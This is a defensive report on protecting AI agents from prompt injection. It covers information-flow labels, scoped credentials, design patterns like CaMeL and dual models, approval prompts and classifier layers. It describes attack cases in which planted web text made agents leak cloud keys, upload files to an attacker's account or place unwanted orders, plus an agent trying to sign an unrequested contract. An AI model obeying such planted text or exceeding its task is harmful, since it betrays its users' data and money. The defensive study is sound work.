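The count of zero successful attacks may overstate how safe a company's own agent would be. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so an attack was unlikely to come from a field they had wrongly trusted. A company that labels its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The researchers also didn't count an attack as successful if the planted text changed the wording of an answer but not the agent's actions.

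One banking task shows how much depends on which data is labelled trusted. The user asked the agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's untrusted description. The policy allowed this because amounts were labelled trusted. But whoever sends a payment also chooses the amount, so a stranger could perhaps trigger the same change by sending an unusual amount, even though he couldn't write instructions in a number.

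### Asking a person less often

When a policy blocks something the user wants, the agent can ask the user for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to agents with labels, because they allowed those agents no human approvals but treated agents without labels as if they needed none. In practice, many agents have to ask before nearly every consequential action because nobody trusts them otherwise. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break the policy.

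The team therefore counted approvals. They also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES and told its planner about the labels and policies so that the planner could avoid unnecessary violations. Before opening hidden data, Prudentia must explain why it needs the data and list what it will do next. The table gives their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
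| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% versus 73.2%). People probably also review each approval request more carefully when there are fewer, since those who see too many start approving them without reading.

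Prudentia reduces the number of approvals by letting the user approve data instead of individual actions. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and the agent can do all ten. This is convenient, but it grants a much broader permission. If the email also contains an eleventh task that the user missed while skimming, the approval covers that too. Kolluri and colleagues left out an equivalent blanket permission to share a piece of private data, because whether sharing is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

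Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. Planted text diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. However, this test is about as favourable to Prudentia as one could choose, because the user only ever wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent can do both without reading what strangers wrote.

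In both tests, the researchers assumed that the person approves honest actions and stops hostile ones. The results therefore measure how often an agent has to ask for approval, but not how safe it is when it does. The guarantees also cover only attacks by outsiders. Prudentia and FIDES treat the user's words as trusted, so their labels don't protect against a user who jailbreaks the model.

### Whose credentials the agent should use

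A policy inside the agent's software is one defence. The systems the agent connects to, such as a mail server or a database, also restrict what it can do, depending on whose credentials it presents. A credential is a string, such as a password or an access token, that proves who is making a request.

The easiest choice is to give the agent its user's login. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* points out that a hijacked agent then has all of that user's privileges. The records also can't show whether Maria or her assistant deleted a file. Another common choice is to give the agent a single powerful account that it uses for everyone. This recreates Hardy's confused deputy, as with the shop's assistant that could look up every customer's order.

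OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording whom it is working for. When a user starts a task, the system creates a token tied to the user, the agent and the purpose of the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular system and action. The mail server can then check that the agent is working for that user and that the task includes sending email. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as whatever a computer system grants permissions to, and therefore as the unit of accountability. An agent with its own identity is a principal, so the company can give it narrower permissions than its user has.

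In an ideal system, the agent could do only what all of the following allow:

user's privileges ∩ agent's privileges ∩ task's scope ∩ privileges of everyone whose text it has read.

Credentials can enforce the first three. The last one changes as the agent reads, so enforcing it requires labels or a system that issues new credentials during the task.

The scope of the task matters even when no individual permission looks excessive. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It has permission to pay that vendor and the price is within its spending limit, so it tries to renew. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI therefore recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments.

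Credentials should also stay out of the model's prompt and out of any file it can open. In November 2025, Willison described an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, that began with instructions in tiny type on a web page. The tool's file reader could not open the file that held the user's cloud keys, so the model printed the file with a general-purpose command instead. Willison advises deployers to assume that an agent's keys may leak, and to use keys for test accounts with strict spending limits. Better still, a separate program can hold the key and add it to approved requests. The model never sees the key, so it can't steal it if hijacked, but it can still misuse the key through requests the program approves.

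An attacker can also supply their own credentials. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, could contact only a short list of websites, one of which was Anthropic's own service for developers. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor planted text that contained an attacker's key for that service and told the agent to use the key to upload the user's files. The upload was allowed because the service was on the list, and the files went into the attacker's account. The software should have checked whose account the key belonged to as well as the address.

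Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but a hijacked agent can copy a mailbox in minutes, so limiting what a credential can access usually helps more than making it expire early. A company also needs a way to withdraw credentials in an emergency. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may leave its tokens valid in other systems, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way, so whoever responds to an attack has to stop the agent and cancel its tokens.

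## How can an agent be designed so that a hijacked model can do little harm?

Labels let an agent's software decide, one tool call at a time, what the agent may do after reading a stranger's text. A deployer can also design the agent so that such text has little influence on its decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe for whatever receives it, so it can't contain text that hijacks the next model or a link that leaks data. In his commentary on the paper, Willison interprets the principle strictly, treating anyone who gets words into the prompt as in control of everything the model then writes, including its tool calls.

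A general-purpose agent can hardly meet this standard. It needs powerful tools because its user could ask for anything, and it has to keep using them after reading whatever the job requires. Better training and better attack detectors would help, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect both to remain brittle as long as they rely on the current kind of language model. They cite image recognition, where researchers have known for over a decade that doctored pictures can fool a classifier and still have no complete fix. They therefore describe six design patterns that limit what an agent can do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) see research since 2024 converging on the same strategy of enforcing security outside the model.

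One of the paper's examples can illustrate most of the patterns. Maria asks her assistant, which can read and write her email and calendar, to send today's schedule to her boss, John. Anyone can send her a calendar invitation. An attacker has sent one for this afternoon and used its description to tell the assistant to forward him her mailbox. An ordinary agent decides what to do next only after reading the calendar, including the attacker's invitation.

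### Action selector

In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a list of actions that a programmer wrote in advance, and it never sees their results. It might turn Maria's request into `email_schedule(day=today, to=manager)`. Ordinary software then reads the calendar, lays out the entries and sends them to John.

The invitation can't hijack a model that never reads it. But the software copies the invitation's text along with everything else, so the text may still reach John and could hijack any assistant that reads his mail. The programmer can avoid this by sending only the time of each entry, or by leaving out invitations Maria hasn't accepted.

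The drawback is that the assistant can take only the actions that somebody listed beforehand. If Maria wants the schedule without her dentist's appointment and nobody wrote that option, she has to make that version herself. The pattern also doesn't stop a hostile user from choosing any action on the list, so the deployer has to make sure each one is safe even when such a user chooses it.

### Plan then execute

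The agent can do more if it may read the calendar after committing to a plan. Before it reads anything untrusted, the model writes down its tool calls:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to john@company.com, with the text to be filled in later.

Software then limits the agent to the steps on this list. The invitation may hijack the model when it reads the calendar and writes the email. But the model still can't forward the mailbox, because the plan contains no such step, or send the schedule to the attacker, because the plan already names the recipient.

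The attacker can still write the body of the email. John might get a schedule with a meeting missing, or a request to approve an invoice. The request is worse than an ordinary forged email because it comes from Maria's own account. Fixing the plan therefore protects the choice of actions and, in this case, the recipient, but not the content.

How much that matters depends on the task. If Maria asks for a reply to an email from the attacker, the plan makes him the recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a hijacked model could then look up more of her email than the reply needs and hide it in the reply in invisible characters. Similarly, if the plan is to find some files and move them, an attacker could have the agent move secret files to a public network drive. Software can narrow the plan by fixing as many details as possible, such as which folder to search, before the model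 reads anything.

The agent also can no longer change its plan partway through. If the calendar it reads is empty today because Maria keeps her meetings in another one, the agent sends John an empty schedule.

### Map-reduce

One invitation can change the whole email because one model reads all the entries together. The map-reduce pattern, named after a method for splitting large computations across many machines, gives each entry to a separate model. These models have no tools and must answer in a format with no room for instructions. Software or another model then combines the answers.

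For the schedule, each model could label its entry as an internal meeting, a client meeting, travel or private. Software would check that the answer is one of those four labels, add the time from the calendar and leave out the private entries. The hostile invitation can cause its model to mislabel it, but it can't affect the other entries. Its sender gains almost nothing, since he could have made the invitation look like a client meeting anyway.

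This design works well for sorting and filtering but badly when the answer depends on several entries. For example, no model in it could detect that the morning and afternoon meetings are about the same contract. It also needs a model call for every entry, which is practical for eight meetings but less so for 10,000 emails.

### Two models

Map-reduce is a special case of a design that Willison (2023) proposed about two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The design splits the assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and has the tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes data between them. FIDES, the agent with labels, uses the same split, with its planner as the privileged model.

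The privileged model would instruct the quarantined model to turn Maria's calendar into a readable schedule, and then instruct the controller to email the schedule to John. The privileged model receives only names for the calendar and the schedule, such as `$VAR1`, and never their contents.

The privileged model must never see text that the quarantined model wrote freely. Willison lets it see the quarantined model's answer only if the controller has checked that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

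In this task, the attacker can change only the body of the email, as under a fixed plan. This design is more flexible, though, because the privileged model has still read only Maria's words. It therefore keeps all its tools and can take her next request without anyone committing to a plan for the whole session.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single bug that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. Users can also be tricked into undoing the separation. A hijacked quarantined model could show Maria her private data as a block of scrambled text and tell her to paste it into a website to get a funny picture.

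A wrong answer from the quarantined model can also leak data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses agents of this kind. An injection can only make an answer wrong and can't add a tool call to the plan, but the plan still uses the wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply, and the plan automatically sends the reply.

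Labels stop this leak, but they also make the software refuse the honest reply, because it is based on the same notes. A deployer who wants the agent to send such replies must either have someone approve them or give the quarantined model only the notes the recipient may see.

### Code then execute

The privileged model can also write its plan as a short program:

```
entries = calendar.read(today)
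text = quarantined_model("List these meetings by time", entries)
email.send(to="john@company.com", body=text)
```

Unlike a list of steps, a program can repeat a step for each of Maria's colleagues, or do one thing if a meeting is in the office and another if it isn't. The attacker still controls `text` and may be able to influence which branch runs, but he can't add a line to the program.

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it fixes a flaw in his own design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. In Willison's design, the privileged model has to leave finding the address to the quarantined model. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined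 model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant will send the document there, even though every step of the plan is what the user asked for.

John's address was safe in the earlier examples only because it came from a trusted source, such as Maria's request or the company directory. If the assistant had to find it in her recent emails, the people who wrote those emails could supply a different one.

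CaMeL's privileged model writes a program in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter records which values come from which others, much as the labels in FIDES do, so an address taken from the notes counts as untrusted. A policy can let the program email known addresses but make it ask the user before emailing any other.

CaMeL offers far stronger protection than a detector that catches 99% of attacks, but somebody has to write its security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with such policies. Users may also get so many approval requests that they accept them all. According to Willison, the CaMeL paper states that prompt injection is not fully solved.

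*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL lost comparatively little usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and was much more secure than simpler defences such as limiting the tools for each task or marking untrusted text in the prompt. The paper predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems plausible when a task fails because the model wrote a poor program, but a better model still can't base its plan on facts it isn't allowed to see.

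### Context minimisation

The previous patterns rely on the user's prompt being safe, but the user may be an attacker or may have pasted in text from a hostile website. Under context minimisation, the system uses the prompt to choose an action, then removes the prompt before the model writes its answer.

Suppose Maria copies a paragraph from a website into her request, and the paragraph contains a hidden instruction to add a malicious link to the schedule. One model turns the request into a command to fetch today's calendar. The software then discards the request, and a second model writes the schedule from the calendar alone, so the hidden instruction never reaches it.

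The pasted text can still affect the first step, for example by making the model fetch the wrong day or choose another available action. The calendar also still contains the hostile invitation, so this pattern has to be combined with one of the others. Willison said he was slightly confused by the pattern, but he reads it as working only if the returned data cannot contain anything from the original prompt. A search of a customer's own support messages would not meet this condition, because the customer could have put the instruction in an earlier message.

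The answer also doesn't reflect anything the command left out. If Maria explained that John is new and doesn't know the clients' names, the second model won't take that into account.

### Combining the patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise combining patterns, since no single one is likely to be enough. For Maria's schedule, a deployer could fix the plan, take John's address from the company directory, have a separate model label each entry, and let software write the email from the labels and times. The worst an attacker could then do is put a false meeting in the schedule. Anyone who can send Maria an invitation can do that without the model, so this design adds almost no harm.

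One remaining problem is that an attacker may still be able to stop the job, for instance by sending so many invitations that the assistant never finishes. This is a nuisance when the assistant is preparing a daily schedule, but serious when an agent passes on alarms. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 published defences and found none that protects against this sort of attack.

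The patterns also depend on knowing which text is untrusted. If the deployer trusts everything colleagues write, a hostile colleague's text can go straight to the model that has access to the tools. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) concludes that deployers still need a classifier to detect attacks from insiders and mislabelled sources. A deployer can reduce the problem by treating all text except the user's own request as untrusted, but this makes the agent less useful to people who mostly work with colleagues.

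### When the agent has to read before it can decide

These patterns work for sending a schedule because Maria's request already determines what to do, but many useful requests don't. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, wants it to read the error message, form a theory, open another file and try something else. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that in long tasks generally, the right next step may change when the agent finds that an approval has arrived or a permission has expired.

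Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. They find that 34 of the 41 defences can't handle them because those defences check the agent's behaviour only against the user's prompt. The 34 include filters and retrained models as well as restricted designs, and some can handle such tasks if a person steps in. Wang and colleagues count CaMeL among the 34 and FIDES among the seven exceptions.

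A yes-or-no count also doesn't show how much the tasks differ. Wang and colleagues distinguish five kinds of task, and the table gives invented requests for four of them, after the original schedule. In the table, a fixed program handles each request with no further checks.

| Maria's request | What outside text decides | The most an attacker can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send today's schedule to my boss | The wording of the email | A false message to John |
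| Send it to the client I'm meeting at noon, whose address is in the invitation | The recipient | He gets the schedule himself |
| If John's email says he's away, send it to his deputy | Which of two branches runs | The wrong one of two people gets it |
| Send John the cheapest hotel quote in my inbox | The result of a comparison | His own hotel wins with a false price |
| Do whatever John asks in his latest email | The actions themselves | A fixed program can't do this task |

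The middle three requests depend on what the agent reads, but the deployer can still list every possible outcome beforehand. If the company doesn't mind which of the two people sees the schedule, it doesn't matter that an attacker can choose between them. For the second request, software could accept only addresses from the company's list of clients. This takes the deployer some work and leads to an occasional refusal.

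Willison's example from 2023 is also easier to make safe than it looks. He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list with the action items from a colleague's latest email. A program can fetch the email, have a quarantined model extract the items, and then add them to the list itself. An attacker could add a silly item, but Willison would see it. The assistant could do real harm only if he also asked it to carry out the items.

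The objection holds for the last row. If a user wants an agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote, no design can let the agent obey that text without being affected by it. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to follow the commands in a software project's README file. Programmers often want this, which is probably why the most popular coding agents don't work like CaMeL.

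Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, AgentPI, with tasks and attacks of all five kinds. They tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Four change the wording or layout of the prompt, and four control which tools the agent may call.

The two strongest defenses, Progent and Melon, stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the agent call a different tool, and nearly all that abused a user's permission to follow instructions in a file. They did little against attacks that changed a detail such as an account number, steered the agent into the wrong branch, or corrupted a comparison. In those cases the agent calls a tool it is allowed to call, so checking only the tool doesn't reveal the attack.

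The defenses also made the agent less useful or slower. Without an attack, Progent's score for usefulness fell below 0.3 out of 1. It ran in 79% of the normal time, but only because it gave up on many tasks early. Melon took nearly twice as long as the undefended agent, and Task Shield, which has another model check each action against the user's goal, took three times as long.

However, none of the eight is a dual-model agent or writes its plan as code. The closest is a filter that has the model choose its tools before it starts. The test therefore shows that controlling tool calls isn't enough, but it doesn't measure how many fewer of these tasks an agent would complete using the six patterns. The best evidence on that is still the test of FIDES, which completed about half of AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o, while an ordinary agent completed 84%.

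Wang and colleagues also argue that older benchmarks make restricted designs look better than they are because the user's prompt fully specifies every task. They include AgentDojo, which is an overstatement because many of its banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and FIDES lost points there for refusing. But most everyday requests to a coding agent are more like those banking tasks than like Maria's schedule, so a company that wants such an agent should expect a larger loss in performance than the averages suggest.

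### Getting some usefulness back

Several designs from 2026 try to keep the protection while losing less usefulness. *AgentVisor*, from April, has some of the best figures. The most effective kind of planted instruction worked 45.14% of the time against an undefended agent built on GPT-4o, and *AgentVisor* (2026) reports that its design cut this to 0.69%. Usefulness stayed between 63% and 78%, depending on the attack. But the design blocks actions prompted by what the agent reads, and context-dependent tasks consist of such actions, so the figures would probably be worse on AgentPI.

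*DualView* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which affects personal agents such as OpenClaw that run on the user's own computer and share files with people and other programs. Suppose Maria asks such an agent to summarise the market news and save the notes. In a dual-model agent, the privileged model handles the news as a symbol, like `$VAR1`, and can't read the text it stands for. But the saved file has to contain the real text so that Maria can read it. When the agent opens the file next week, the software treats it as Maria's own and shows its contents to the privileged model, including any instructions that came from a news site.

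DualView keeps two versions of everything the agent writes. Maria and her other programs get the original text, while the agent gets symbols in place of any text that came from outsiders, even after saving it to a file and reopening it. The same applies to commands the agent runs, its network traffic and messages from other agents. Software selects which version each tool call uses and keeps the two consistent. DualView works as a plugin, so OpenClaw's developers don't have to change the agent's tools.

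In the team's tests, DualView blocked every attack, including those that went through a saved file. It scored 82.1 on PinchBench, a benchmark of how well agents do useful work. Kim and colleagues describe this as close to an unprotected agent's score. If other tests show the same, DualView avoids much of the usual loss of usefulness for an agent that mainly fetches, files and forwards things. DualView doesn't help with the last row of the table, because the agent still can't read the text it would have to obey.

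*Twin Agent*, also from July, addresses that row more directly. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which has the privileges and never sees the material itself. The second agent can therefore change its plan based on what the first one found. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports that the design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and made attacks substantially less successful on AgentDojo, on a set of programming tasks with planted attacks and on a third benchmark. A deployer can trade usefulness for security, or the reverse, by changing how much the hints may contain.

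But a hint is free text from a model that an attacker may control. Making it shorter leaves less room for an attack, but "delete all the tests" takes only 20 characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered a similar restriction for coding agents, which would see only a formal description of outside code, with names of up to 30 characters. Willison wondered whether even that was safe, and gave the example of a function called `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, a 29-character name that refers to a command that deletes files.

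*Twin Agent* acknowledges that its design is a probabilistic safeguard with no formal guarantee, though it may well be the best available for tasks that nobody can plan in advance. Under worst-case compliance, a deployer should assume that the second agent can be hijacked too, and give it only privileges that would be tolerable if it were.

### What products actually do

Few mainstream products seem to follow the stricter patterns. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that most agents in production rely on either a warning in their standing instructions or a homemade list of permitted actions. Microsoft was promoting an alternative, so it had a reason to make the competition sound weak, but nothing in the published designs of the big browser agents contradicts its claim.

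Microsoft released the alternative, FIDES, on 20 May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who build agents. A company can now add labels and policies to its agent without writing the code for them, but it still has to decide which data to trust and which actions to allow. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* also describes prototypes that bring the same approach to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and to MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models. These prototypes are still some way from everyday use.

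In Google's Chrome browser, a Gemini model plans the agent's actions. Google calls this model "inherently vulnerable" to planted instructions because it reads the pages the agent visits. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the actions it proposes. Google says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic, which Google Cloud describes as isolated.

Willison's design gives the model that reads the page no power to act, whereas Chrome lets that model choose the actions and an isolated critic model can only reject them. This keeps Chrome's agent useful on pages nobody has planned for, but its safety depends on how well the critic evaluates actions, and an attacker only needs to induce a harmful action that the critic classifies as reasonable.

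The gap between research and products leaves users exposed to attacks. Woohyuk Choi, of the Seoul laboratory that built DualView, reports that a single fake review his team planted on a shopping page made three browser agents click buttons their users never meant to press. The agents were Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude for Chrome ordered a product when the user had asked only for a summary of the reviews, and the attack still worked when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

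A fixed plan would have prevented that order, because summarising reviews only requires reading the page, writing the summary and showing it to the user, and none of these steps involves a click. The fake review could still have made the summary wrong. Until products use fixed plans, a deployer can get much of the same protection by leaving the purchase to the customer and giving the agent that reads reviews no ability to click.

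## What do human approval, filters and monitoring add?

Most agents on the market let a model read untrusted text and then act, because stricter designs rule out too much of what users want. Their developers rely on people who approve actions, classifiers that look for attacks, and training. These safeguards stop some attacks and miss others, and a deployer who overestimates them will give a model powers it shouldn't have.

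### What a person can check

A person can refuse a harmful action only if the approval request reveals the harm. Maria can read an email her assistant has drafted and knows whom she meant to send it to, but an attachment is harder to check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note get the agent to put the individual invoice lines into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

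Shell commands, which tell a computer to run a program, reveal even less. Programmers use `make clean` to delete files they can easily regenerate, but what it deletes depends on another file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a project where it deletes only the build folder with one where it deletes the source code and its history. The approval prompt would be the same for both. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a similar example, `python3 setup.py`, which can run any code hidden in the script.

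Wu and colleagues' system takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with the network off, and reports the command's effects to an approver. If the approver refuses, the system restores the snapshot. They tested it with a model as the approver, on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed files. The damage happened in 71.6% of tasks with no approval step and in 7.8% with their system. Without the report, the same approver allowed the damage in 17.6% of tasks and blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. The test didn't include attackers who adapt to the system.

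A code change is easier to check than a command because a reviewer can read every line and run tests before anyone uses the code. But reviewers may not look for signs that the agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with secretly compromised agents. Only 8.6% noticed anything unusual after a warning at the start, and 25% did when an alert interrupted them. In one programming task, none of the technical professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of other participants. The groups were small, but Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that the experts focused on the quality of the work and trusted the way the agent had produced it.

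### How often people catch a harmful request

Approval fatigue is when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

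Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to care than real users do, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts. Even so, a deployer shouldn't assume that its own employees would catch most attacks.

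Better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 people each judge twelve requests, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Honest requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
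| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last kind of prompt tells the user that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from stating the consequence could be chance. People still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests in a test where half the requests were harmful. Real attacks are much rarer, so people expect them less.

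### Asking less often

If people become less attentive as prompts accumulate, a deployer should save approval prompts for actions that could do serious harm. Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions a day and only five could do such harm. If it asks about all 100, some of those five will probably come after the fiftieth prompt, when Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands. Asking about only those five would keep the user's catch rate closer to 17%. Too many prompts can also lead people to turn approval off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

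*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent wait if nobody answers. A sandbox can make many more actions low-risk. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

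Another option is to ask the user to approve the agent's plan once, rather than each action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they are evidently reading them. If the agent writes its plan before reading any untrusted text, and software then enforces the plan, the user also gives approval before an attacker can influence anything.

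Showing people fewer approval prompts isn't enough by itself to stop excessive actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of these seven. Others first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid each type of action. They saw only 10.9 prompts on average but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later.

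Human approval is most useful when the person sees a fact that the attacker couldn't have written. For example, when an email gives a new account number for a supplier, a clerk can compare it with the number already on file. She can still make a mistake, but she would do the same check without the model. Under Meta's Rule of Two, human approval can substitute for removing one of an agent's risky properties. That seems reasonable for a check like this one, but much less so when someone has to approve dozens of shell commands in an afternoon.

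### Two layers in Auto Mode

Anthropic introduced an alternative to most of these prompts, Auto Mode, in March 2026, and made it the default for Claude Code's individual and Team plans that August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers:

1. An input filter scans the files, web pages and other tool results that the agent is about to read. If something looks like an attack, the filter adds a warning to the agent's prompt.
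2. An action classifier, which is itself a language model, checks proposed actions before they run. It blocks those that seem dangerous or that the user hasn't authorised.

The second layer checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, and doesn't check reading files or editing code inside the project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. Text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to influence the decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, ordinary software stops the agent and asks the user.

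The classifier first checks actions quickly, then re-examines only those it flagged. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's internal traffic. Re-examination cut that to 0.4%, but the classifier then missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its user's wishes, up from 6.6%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

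That is still much better than the people in Anthropic's experiment did, since the classifier blocked 89% of the commands that testers saw. But it too has trouble with harm that isn't visible in the command. In Wu and colleagues' test of hidden file destruction, harm still occurred in 62.7% of tasks under Auto Mode, although they ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, so it might do better on Anthropic's own. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

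Filters vary a lot in how much protection they add. When Anthropic tested its browser agent with Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without filters, 7.6% with its older filters and 1.4% with improved ones. A deployer therefore needs to know how much a particular filter lowers the attack success rate.

### When two layers are better than one

Suppose an input filter and an action classifier each miss 5% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply:

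0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

This is right only if the failures are independent, meaning that the classifier is no more likely to miss an attack that the filter has missed. In general,

share both miss = share the filter misses × share of those that the classifier also misses.

| Share of the filter's misses that the classifier also misses | Share both miss | Successes in 1,000 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
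| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 25 |
| 100% | 5% | 50 |

Each layer misses 5% in every row, so a deployer can't tell from separate tests of the two layers whether to expect 2.5 successes or 50. The layers have to be tested together to find out.

Layers often fail together because the same attacks are hard for each of them to catch. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that classifiers did little better than chance at telling apart two versions of an email that differed in one clause. Whether the agent should send anything in response depended on what its user had authorised, which can't be determined from the email alone. Models trained to resist injection also failed on attacks that worked through context like this. Auto Mode's two layers should be less alike than two filters that read the same text, because one examines what comes in and the other examines what the agent does.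 Anthropic says getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either, which seems right, but that doesn't justify multiplying their miss rates as if they failed independently.

The problem is worse if an attacker can test both layers. Even if the layers fail independently, two or three of 1,000 different attacks would be expected to get past both at the deployer's rate of 0.25%. If he can find out which ones, he will send only those, and both layers will miss every attack he sends. The 0.25% rate doesn't apply to him because it is for attacks in general. Limiting repeated attempts helps, except against someone who can practise on his own copy of the system.

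The test of Auto Mode in which no attack succeeded is weak evidence of how much the two layers add, because its attacks were tuned to an older model and the newest models resisted nearly all of them even without the layers.

### Training on more attacks

Developers also train models on attacks that have worked, but training on more attacks may not protect a model better. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. One tool succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. The other succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three new kinds of attack. The most effective hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

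The team attributes this to the more successful tool reusing a few tricks in new words, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Training a model on thousands of versions of one trick teaches it to resist that trick but leaves it vulnerable to others. If a company trains its filter on the same collection of attacks as its model, the two will probably have some of the same gaps.

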